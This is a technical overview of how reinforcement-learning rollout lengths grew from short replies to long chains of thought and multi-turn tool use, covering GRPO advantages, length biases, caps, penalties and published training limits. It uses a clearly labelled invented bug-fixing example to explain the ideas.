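# Growth of rollout length in reinforcement learning for reasoning and agentic language models

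## What a rollout is and how its length is measured

Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the final score. Many papers call this an episode or trajectory.

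In 2022 and 2023, a typical rollout was a single reply of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models. A rollout can now run to a hundred or more rounds of tool use, in which the model searches files, runs programs and reads the results. It often still ends in a single score, which takes far more computation and time to obtain.

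### One training step

A developer can make a training task from a bug that has already been fixed, for example one that made a small Python library's date parser reject 29 February. The prompt contains the user's bug report and an instruction to repair the code. The environment is a container (an isolated miniature computer) that holds the repository as it stood before the fix. The checker is the set of tests that the maintainers wrote for the fix, which are hidden from the model.

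A training step begins when the training program draws this prompt from a large collection, usually along with many others. The policy, which is the model being trained, then makes several attempts at the task, four in this example. At each step of an attempt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the attempts differ.

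In each attempt, the model writes text that ends in a tool call, such as a command to search the repository for the date parser, and then stops generating. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command and adds its output to the context, the running record that the model reads before it writes more. One model output and the environment's reply make up a turn. Turns continue until the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. The checker runs the hidden tests only after that, and the rollout earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

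Each of the four attempts needs its own container, because otherwise edits made in one attempt would appear in another's files. Wolfe makes this point in *Agentic RL*, an overview of how developers train tool-using models, and quotes a team that started 512 containers at once in every training iteration, which eventually crashed the program that managed them. The training program then uses the attempts' scores to compute a small change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The next step starts from the changed policy.

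### The update

The change to the weights follows a rule called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the policy's average reward. aₜ is the token the policy produced at position t, sₜ is the full context at that point, and π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave that token. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. The sum runs over the tokens of a rollout, and E is an average over many rollouts. Following this gradient makes each token the model wrote more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

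Only tokens that the model wrote enter the sum. File contents and test results are in the context and influence what the model writes next, but the training program masks them out of the update. Wolfe describes this masking in ToRL, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems with the help of a code interpreter. Without masking, the model would also learn to predict what the interpreter prints, which is not the purpose of the training.

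The formula leaves open where the advantage comes from. A common answer is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of the four attempts at the date bug succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failed one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some programs divide the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) If all four attempts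 had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the group would have produced no update. Working versions of the algorithm also limit how far one update can move the probabilities, which the two formulas here omit.

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a rollout. The edit that repaired the parser and a pointless look at the changelog in the same attempt both get 1.73. If all four attempts opened with the same search command, and the training program weights all tokens equally, that command gets 1.73 once and −0.58 three times. These cancel out even if the search was sensible. Zhang calls the method a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts, and argues that it becomes less informative as rollouts get longer, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Attempts to improve on it include critics, which are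 second models that predict the final reward from a partly finished rollout, and discounting, which shrinks a reward with distance.

### Measures of length

The number of steps in a rollout depends on what counts as an action. Zhang describes two views, one that treats each token as an action and one that treats the model's whole output in a turn as an action. The same rollout can have thousands of steps in the first view and half a dozen in the second.

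The date bug shows how much the measures can differ. The figures here are invented but not unusual. In the successful attempt, the prompt, including its tool descriptions, takes up 2,000 tokens. The model searches for the parser, opens the file, runs the existing test suite, edits the code, runs the suite again and reports that it has finished. It writes 1,500 tokens, and the environment returns 7,500. Writing takes half a minute at 50 tokens a second, and each run of the test suite takes four minutes.

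In one of the failed attempts, the model starts the same way but edits the wrong function. The test suite still fails, so the model edits and tests again, stopping after five rounds in total.

| Measure | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens (written by the model) | 1,500 | 5,300 |
| Total context tokens (prompt, model output and tool output) | 11,000 | 20,400 |
| Turns | 6 | 14 |
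| Wall-clock time | 8.5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time a human would need for the task | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The failed attempt is three and a half times as long as the successful one in generated tokens, but less than twice as long in total context. The update acts on generated tokens, and producing them takes up most of the model's own working time. Total context has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Wall-clock time determines how long the training program waits for a score. The test suite accounts for nearly all of that time in this example, so a faster model would hardly shorten it. Human time is the same in both columns because it depends on the task and the person assumed to be doing it.

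Token counts can also include the same text more than once. At every turn the model works from the whole context so far, and a service that charges for input at each turn would count that context again each time. For the successful attempt, these inputs add up to about 40,000 tokens, though the context never exceeds 11,000. A published figure for "tokens per rollout" could mean any of the three counts. Zhang cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or some 2,000 tokens a turn. The summary does not separate the tokens the model wrote from those it read.

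The choice of unit matters even more when comparing different kinds of task. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in one turn and without tools. That is about fifteen times as many generated tokens as the successful bug fix, but one sixth as many turns.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, find the same spread among benchmarks and conclude that no single step count defines a long task. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, instead sets a time limit of up to eight hours.

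### Required and realized length

The failed attempt at the date bug took 14 turns, which is more than the bug required. Wang and colleagues distinguish the required horizon of a task from the realized horizon of a run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In an extreme case they describe, from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. It sent its question to the wrong person and then waited. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes. It counts as long when measured in turns, but in the last 81 turns the agent only reported that it was still waiting.

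Required length is the harder of the two to determine. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, and treats this as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which system attempts it. In practice, the number also depends on the tools. An agent with a command that searches the whole repository needs fewer actions than one that must open the files one at a time. The task description doesn't give the minimum either, so the natural estimate is the shortest successful run so far, which a better policy may later beat.

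The same paper warns against confusing a long horizon with a long context. If a harness keeps summarizing or discarding old material, a model can complete a task with very many steps in a small context window. The total context at the end of such a run would understate how much work the model did.

When average rollout length grows during training, the average alone doesn't show whether the developer introduced harder tasks, the model learned to check its work, or the model is repeating itself more often without making progress. Measuring length separately for successful and failed rollouts on a fixed set of tasks is more informative, though even successful rollouts may contain many unnecessary steps.

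### Training rollouts, deployed runs and METR's time horizon

Most of the long durations in news about AI do not refer to training, and some describe how long a deployed model ran. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by late 2025 Anthropic said its model Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, and had built a workplace chat application that way. This does not imply that Anthropic trained Claude on 30-hour rollouts, because a harness can keep a deployed model running well past the length of its training rollouts by replacing the context with a summary when it fills up.

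The other widespread figure, the 50% time horizon, measures difficulty. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on each task several times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon is not the length of time agents can act by themselves. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go.

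In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, put the model's time horizon at up to sixteen hours and stressed that this means success only half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a horizon of 4 hours for the same model at 80% success. A rollout's length does not depend on a chosen success rate. The top of METR's scale also relies mostly on estimates. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

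A model with a 16-hour horizon could therefore have been trained on rollouts of twenty minutes or of ten hours. Large laboratories seldom publish the rollout lengths that would settle the question. Chen and colleagues, who collected 1,547 papers on long tasks, acknowledge that their survey under-represents industrial work not described in public papers. The published evidence comes mainly from academic groups and from companies that release their models' weights.

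The reported number of turns in a rollout is often a cap rather than an average. Most of the ToRL experiments, for example, allowed only one tool call per problem. Wolfe reports that allowing a second call improved results moderately but slowed training considerably, so the researchers mostly kept to one. The low turn counts in those experiments result from this limit, so they don't show how many calls the problems required.

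## From single responses to long chains of thought, 2023 to 2025

Reinforcement learning became a standard part of language-model development as a way to get models to follow instructions. Human raters compared replies to the same prompt, and developers trained a reward model to predict which reply the raters would prefer. The policy then learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022. Raters preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) presents this result as early evidence of how much reinforcement learning could add.

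These rollouts of about 500 tokens tended to stay short under the usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). Developers typically deducted a small penalty from the reward at every token, based on how far the policy had drifted from the starting model. These penalties add up, so at the same drift per token, a 2,000-token reply loses four times as much as a 500-token one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) suggests that this can prevent responses from getting longer. Reward models could instead favor longer replies if raters liked them. To reduce that bias when training a reward model, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected replies at comparable lengths.

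### Early experiments on Llama 2

Ross Taylor, who led reasoning research on Meta's Llama models and now runs the company General Reasoning, describes an early attempt to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning. His team's previous model, Galactica, could work through a problem in a tagged section before answering. With Llama 2, Taylor tried to use reinforcement learning to improve what the model wrote in that section.

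The team first continued Llama 2's pre-training on mathematics and science, because the original mathematical data was poor. It then ran PPO with rewards for answers that could be checked, and started the critic from a model already good at judging finished answers. Everything had to fit in a context window of about 4,000 tokens. Taylor recalls state-of-the-art internal results on mathematics and reasoning. But accuracy did not rise as the model used more tokens on a problem, and the team did not see it recheck a step and backtrack, as later reasoning models often do. Meta never published the work, so there are no published scores to compare with later ones.

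Taylor returned to the puzzle about two years later, when DeepSeek released a model that did backtrack, using what looked to him like the same idea. He now gives three explanations: better base models, more computation for reinforcement learning, and larger context windows. He proposed all three after the fact, and no experiment changed one while holding the others fixed. The context window is most obviously connected to length, because in a small window an attempt that goes wrong after 3,000 tokens has little room left to start again.

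### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, along with an experimental model called R1-Zero. R1-Zero is more informative about length because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The tasks had checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags, regardless of the response's length.

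Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, or 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million over the run's 10,400 steps. The average response grew steadily longer during training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues found that the model increasingly checked earlier steps and explored alternatives in its responses. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

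DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that. Both accuracy and length jumped when the cap went up. An attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer can't earn the reward for correctness, so the lower cap had probably been limiting both. Part of the jump in length probably came from responses that would have been cut off at 32,768 tokens and could now continue.

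DeepSeek's failed attempts support Taylor's point about base models. The company first tried the method on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their responses also grew longer, but became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. The pre-training text probably matters as well. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero did not have to learn written reasoning from scratch.

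For the final R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. On a set of 2024 mathematics competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

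Generating many separate short answers helped much less than lengthening a single response. Taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with single responses. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to separate attempts being unable to build on one another. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

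DeepSeek released a revised R1 in May 2025. DeepSeek reports that the first version averaged 12,000 tokens per AIME question and the new one 23,000, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%. Zhang's figure of 23,000 for R1 matches the May version. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1 0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* notes that DeepSeek credited the improvements to more computation and better algorithms in post-training, so longer reasoning was not the only change.

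These averages come from tests, and training rollouts may have been shorter or longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses them to estimate that the first generation of reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per rollout.

A model can also learn to write long chains of thought by imitation, without going through long rollouts itself. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens and came largely from its own reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

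### Kimi k1.5

In the R1-Zero experiment, response length grew as a by-product of training for correct answers. In *Kimi k1.5*, published the same month, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately scaled length. They extended the context window used in reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy and response length rose together during training. To make such long responses practical, they used partial rollouts, which carry an unfinished response over to a later training step.

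The limit of 128,000 tokens is 32 times the window in the Llama 2 experiments, but typical responses were far shorter. Moonshot also worked on getting similar accuracy from fewer tokens, which suggests that some tokens in long responses were not useful.

### Why responses grew

If, among several attempts at the same problem, those in which the model checks its work succeed more often than those in which it answers at once, GRPO gives the checking attempts positive advantages on average. The update then makes their tokens more likely, including the ones that began the check. The next batch contains more checking, so its responses are longer even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

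The mechanism only requires longer attempts to do better on the same problem. Across different problems, longer attempts often do worse, because hard problems take more tokens and models still fail them more often. Extra reasoning may therefore still help even if wrong answers are longer on average.

A second cause is how training programs average over tokens. GRPO, as DeepSeek first published it, sums the policy gradient over a response's tokens and divides the sum by the response's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of longer wrong answers.

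In a group of four mathematics answers with the same rewards as the attempts at the date bug, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If one wrong answer is 1,000 tokens long and another is 8,000, dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.58 / 1,000 in the short answer and −0.58 / 8,000 in the long one. The update thus penalises each token of the longer answer only an eighth as much. Among correct answers, it reinforces each token of the shorter ones more strongly. Dividing by length therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

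The same problem affects some versions of PPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in several open-source programs, including SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, both built to reproduce R1-Zero-style training. It is less clear whether the problem affected R1-Zero itself. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and has no division by length, but it doesn't specify how the training code averaged over tokens.

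### Separating useful length from the bias

If dividing by response length makes wrong answers longer, removing that division should shorten them without reducing accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested this with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO used tokens more efficiently and kept the same reasoning performance, so at least some of the extra length under ordinary GRPO did not improve performance.

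*R²PO* (2026) measured a model's average response length on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. This fits the predicted bias, but the 5% increase is much smaller than the growth in R1-Zero, and the model may have failed on different problems before and after training.

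*RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. The paper concludes that people often mistake this kind of growth for the model learning to reason.

The length bias in GRPO's loss does not explain all growth in response length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones, using both the original loss and the corrected loss from Dr. GRPO. The pattern in accuracy was the same with both, so the bias did not explain what the model gained from each kind of answer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied R1-Zero's approach to a range of open models and found that length and accuracy rose together in most cases. In some unstable runs, however, responses filled up with repetition until they hit the limit,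 and one model produced gibberish in a mixture of languages.

*DAPO* (2025), from a team led by the Chinese company ByteDance, changes the averaging in a different way. It adds up the contributions of all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total length:

(1 / Σᵢ |oᵢ|) · Σᵢ Σₜ (contribution of token t in response i)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. If the four answers in the example total 13,000 tokens, every token in every wrong answer has a weight of −0.58 / 13,000. Tokens in long wrong answers are no longer penalized less than tokens in short ones. Tokens in correct answers also have the same weight regardless of the answer's length, so useful reasoning can still lengthen responses.

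The team added its changes to GRPO one at a time, training a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family and testing it on AIME 2024:

| Training method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leave cut-off responses out of the update | 36% |
| + allow larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + apply a gradual penalty near the length cap | 41% |
| + weight all tokens in the group equally | 42% |
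| + replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Equal weighting added one percentage point, which is less than a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. Its main benefits were steadier training and healthier growth in length. The two changes in how overlong responses were treated added nine points together. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have divided the gains differently. Even so, the results agree with those for Dr. GRPO, where correcting the average also made length a better guide to what the model had learned but had little direct effect on accuracy.

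### Caps and cut-off responses

Every training program needs a cap on response length, because a response that never ends would use computation indefinitely. A low cap at the start saves money while most responses are short. Developers can raise it later if it begins to cut off good attempts, as DeepSeek did at step 8,200.

Average response length is a poor guide to when to raise the length cap. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tracked the share of responses that hit the cap and the average length of those that ended on their own. A higher cap may help if responses that end normally are getting longer and more accurate. If the growth comes from responses that repeat themselves until they hit the cap, raising it will mostly produce more repetition.

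Developers also have to decide what reward a cut-off response should get. Counting it as wrong is simplest and discourages rambling, but it also penalizes an attempt that was a few hundred tokens away from a correct answer. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update, as DAPO did first, avoids this problem, and the six-point gain in the table suggests that the penalties had been substantially harming training. But the model then learns nothing from responses that would never have finished.

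As a compromise, the team next allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens without a penalty and set the hard limit at 20,480. Between the two, the penalty grew linearly from 0 to 1, so a response of 18,432 tokens lost half a point. One extra token no longer completely changed a response's reward. *UloRL* (2025), which describes a method for training on very long outputs, adopts DAPO's equal weighting of tokens but not this penalty.

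### Length penalties

A cap only affects the longest responses. A length penalty can also discourage unnecessary tokens in responses that finish well below it. Moonshot applied one in Kimi k1.5 after noticing that responses became excessively long during training. For each response, the program compares its length with the shortest and longest responses to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

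The length term λ is added to the reward for a correct response, but to the reward for an incorrect one only if λ is negative. If the responses to a problem range from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, λ is 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 5,000, and −0.5 at 8,000. An incorrect response therefore loses 0.5 at 8,000 tokens but gains nothing at 2,000, since otherwise the model could earn reward by giving up quickly. Hard problems can still have long answers because each response is compared only with others to the same problem.

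Du and colleagues trained without the length penalty at first and introduced it later, because early in training the model may need long, clumsy attempts to find any correct answers, and the penalty would discourage such attempts.

They also used reinforcement learning with a length penalty to produce a separate model for short answers. It scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length DeepSeek reports for the first R1 on AIME questions. R1 scored 19 percentage points higher on the same test, but the two models had different training, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost with shorter answers.

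NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a length penalty that is switched on and off during training. The penalty term falls along a cosine curve, from its highest value for a very short response to its lowest at the context limit. In one example schedule, the term is active for 100 updates and then off for 500. The off periods are meant to keep the model from getting stuck at short lengths.

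NVIDIA cut the training context from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens between two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and overall accuracy still improved. The later version also had 1,000 more training steps, so the smaller context may not have caused the improvement. But the result shows that reinforcement learning can keep improving a model without ever-longer responses.

### Length and token efficiency in 2026

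Long reasoning makes each use of a model slower and more expensive for users. The May 2025 version of R1 was more accurate, but it used almost twice as many tokens per question. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* describes a more recent DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, as better than its predecessor at reasoning, programming and agentic work, with shorter outputs. Google Cloud gives no token counts, so it is unclear how much shorter the outputs are. The model's context window holds up to a million tokens, so the space available to a model is no longer a good guide to the length of its answers.

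Researchers developing training methods have also used token use as a measure of success. *R²PO*, which separates the policy that explores during training from the one that gives final answers, averaged 204 tokens on correct GSM8K answers, compared with 212 for GRPO. Zhang's survey of work up to July 2026 puts reasoning rollouts at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics but between 10,000 and more than 30,000 for difficult competition problems. Rollouts that use tools routinely reach several hundred thousand tokens over many turns.

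## From single answers to tool-using rollouts lasting hours, 2025 and 2026

A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens and still be a single answer, because the model receives no new information between the prompt and the score. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues call single-answer problems a degenerate case of multi-turn interaction, in which the environment gives no feedback (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A software agent gets feedback after every action, and its next action depends on it.

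Tool output often takes up more of the context than the model's own writing. Turns become the natural unit for describing an attempt, and its running time depends on test suites, websites and databases as well as the model.

### One repair, turn by turn

The table breaks down the invented totals for the successful attempt at the date bug, starting from the prompt of 2,000 tokens.

| Turn | Action | Tokens written | Tokens returned | Context afterwards | Time |
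|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the date parser | 200 | 600 | 2,800 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | Open the file | 150 | 3,800 | 6,750 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | Run the test suite | 150 | 1,600 | 8,500 | 4 minutes 3 seconds |
| 4 | Edit the parser | 600 | 100 | 9,200 | 12 seconds |
| 5 | Run the test suite again | 100 | 1,400 | 10,700 | 4 minutes 2 seconds |
| 6 | Report that the work is finished | 300 | – | 11,000 | 6 seconds |

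The model writes 150 tokens to open the file and receives 3,800 tokens of code, more than it writes in the whole attempt. Those tokens stay in the context for the remaining turns. If the model had first opened ten wrong files of the same size, it would have added 39,500 tokens to the context, of which it would have written only 1,500.

The model runs the same command in turns 3 and 5 but gets different results because the edit in between changed the files. More thinking before turn 3 could not have replaced the list of failing tests. A bad edit also stays in the files until the model notices and reverses it, whereas a mistake in a chain of thought leaves only text.

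The software that runs between turns can also introduce errors. LMSYS (2026), an organization that develops open-source tools for running and training language models, describes how each output passes through message parsing, tool execution and a chat template, the fixed layout in which a model receives a conversation. If this processing changes how the text divides into tokens, the training program can adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never wrote. The remedy is to keep the original tokens from one turn to the next.

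Developers must also decide whether the model's thinking from earlier turns stays in the context. Moonshot kept it when training its July 2026 model, Kimi K3. The company's launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) warns that output can become highly unstable if a harness leaves out the earlier thinking. Keeping it makes the context grow faster, since every turn adds its reasoning as well as its tool call.

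Test runs take up most of the time in the date-bug example, but this isn't always so. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter codepointer, reports that during Kimi K3's training the model's own computation can take up about 98% of the lifetime of a sandbox (an isolated environment like the container in the example). A faster test suite would hardly shorten such a rollout. The balance depends on the task, so the number of turns is a poor guide to a rollout's duration.

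### How length changes during training

Some of the most detailed measurements come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The institute trained separate copies of its largest model on different kinds of work and logged how the rollouts changed. The report's token counts cover everything after the initial prompt, including tool output.

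The search model had one tool that returned up to ten documents with short extracts and another that fetched the text of a page. Its average rollout grew from 53,700 to 62,000 tokens, of which the model wrote only 9,100 at the start and 10,100 at the end. About 84% of a rollout was tool output. Retrieved text accounted for 7,300 of the 8,300 tokens of growth, and the model wrote the other 1,000.

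The share of rollouts that hit the 96,000-token context limit also rose, from 14.3% to 22.4%. The average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but that average excludes the rollouts that hit the limit. Counting them as zero gives 47.6% at the start and 47.9% at the end, because the model got better at the searches it finished but left more searches unfinished.

On knowledge work, where the model had to produce documents and other files, the average rollout grew from 27,100 to 35,900 tokens while the number of turns fell from 20.0 to 14.1. The average turn therefore grew from about 1,400 tokens to 2,500. Fewer malformed tool calls could explain part of the drop of six turns, but not all of it, because the model made only 0.56 such calls per rollout at the start. The reward rose from 69.3% to 80.3%.

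The model trained on general tool use, including tasks with a simulated customer, showed the more familiar increase in rollout length, from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens and from 13.4 to 19.3 turns. Its reward rose from 47.3% to 53.0%.

*MiroThinker* (2025), which describes an open research agent, makes the stronger claim that longer interaction with tools is a third way to improve a model, alongside size and context length. It calls this "interactive scaling." After reinforcement learning, its 30-billion-parameter model made substantially longer sequences of tool calls than the version trained only on examples, and accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 8 to 10 points on average. But the training also changed the model's choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra calls. Longer interaction isn't always necessary for improvement, since the model in *K2-Horizon*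 gained 11 points on knowledge work while taking fewer turns.

The growth figures in *K2-Horizon* are hard to interpret, partly because training on these agentic tasks did not wait for every rollout to finish before updating the model. Long rollouts therefore tended to arrive in later batches, which alone could raise the average length. *K2-Horizon* says that its trends describe the contents of the batches and do not establish a change per task.

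Second, the institute divided each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote, so that long rollouts wouldn't dominate short ones. The same division causes the length bias in DeepSeek's original GRPO, so it could account for some of the growth in tool use. The published curves don't show how much of the growth came from this bias and how much from useful extra work.

### Making room for more turns

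The context window was already a constraint for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (June 2025). Moonshot trained this web-research agent to use a search tool, a text browser and a code interpreter, with a reward for the final outcome. Without memory management, such an agent could overflow its context within ten rounds. Moonshot added a mechanism that keeps important information and discards unneeded documents, which extended a single rollout to more than 50 rounds. In an early comparison, a model trained with this mechanism used 30% more rounds and performed better than one trained without it.

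The finished agent averaged 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task, so a typical run used less than half of the available rounds. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning.

Moonshot also discouraged needlessly long rollouts. In a successful rollout, it multiplied each step's reward by a discount factor once for every step remaining. If the factor were 0.98, for example, an action ten steps before the end would receive 82% of the reward, and one fifty steps before the end would receive 36%. Early actions therefore earned more in a short successful rollout than in a long one. The 23-step average reflects this discount as well as what the tasks required.

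In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate memory. When their research agent's context passes a threshold, a second model condenses the history into claims the agent can trust, claims other sources contradict and claims that still need checking. The agent then continues in a fresh context window. For training, they cut each rollout at these points, so an attempt with three condensations becomes four training sequences that each fit in the window. A single final outcome still determines the reward. The window size therefore does not limit the length of the whole rollout, and reporting only the window size would understate that length.

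### Published training lengths

Moonshot extended a single context window the furthest. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) lists "million-token agentic RL" among the model's advances. According to codepointer, an experiment at this length can run on a few hundred GPUs. The model's design helps because most of its layers summarize earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory instead of storing an entry for each one.

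A million tokens is the maximum, and rollout lengths vary widely below it. Moonshot also trained K3 at three levels of reasoning effort, each with a per-problem token budget, and gave a reward of −1 to attempts that exceeded the budget. It started with the largest budget and lowered it to produce the models that reason with fewer tokens. Even if Moonshot published an average rollout length for K3, that figure would mix these levels.

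Most other open projects set their limits far lower. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), on a model from the Korean company Naver, reports a window of 44,000 tokens for training general agents and 128,000 for software agents. The window includes the prompt, which in software tasks can take up to 8,000 tokens, so at least 120,000 remain for the attempt.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a window of 128,000 tokens and allows up to 300 turns on software tasks. These limits come from experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. Developers also used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, but its limits may differ.

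*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, also allows 300 turns but lets the model write at most 1,024 tokens in each. This rules out long single-turn reasoning like DeepSeek-R1's, so a rollout can become long only by adding turns.

The table compares these figures. "Cap" means the maximum allowed for a rollout, and the averages for *K2-Horizon* are from the end of training.

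| Published | Set-up | Tokens per rollout | Turns per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Moonshot AI, web research | – | Average 23 in the finished agent; more than 50 possible |
| 2025 | Software agents cited by Zhang | Average about 131,000 | Average about 64 |
| January 2026 | *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, general agents | Cap 44,000 | – |
| January 2026 | *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, software | Cap 128,000 | – |
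| July 2026 | Hou and colleagues, software | Cap 128,000 | Cap 300 |
| July 2026 | *Kimi K3*, agentic tasks | Context of 1 million | – |
| October 2026 | Kang and colleagues, software and terminal work | Cap of 1,024 written per turn | Cap 300 |
| November 2026 | *K2-Horizon*, search | Cap 96,000; average 62,000 | – |
| November 2026 | *K2-Horizon*, knowledge work | Cap 128,000; average 35,900 | Average 14.1 |
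| November 2026 | *K2-Horizon*, tool use | Cap 128,000; average 18,300 | Average 19.3 |

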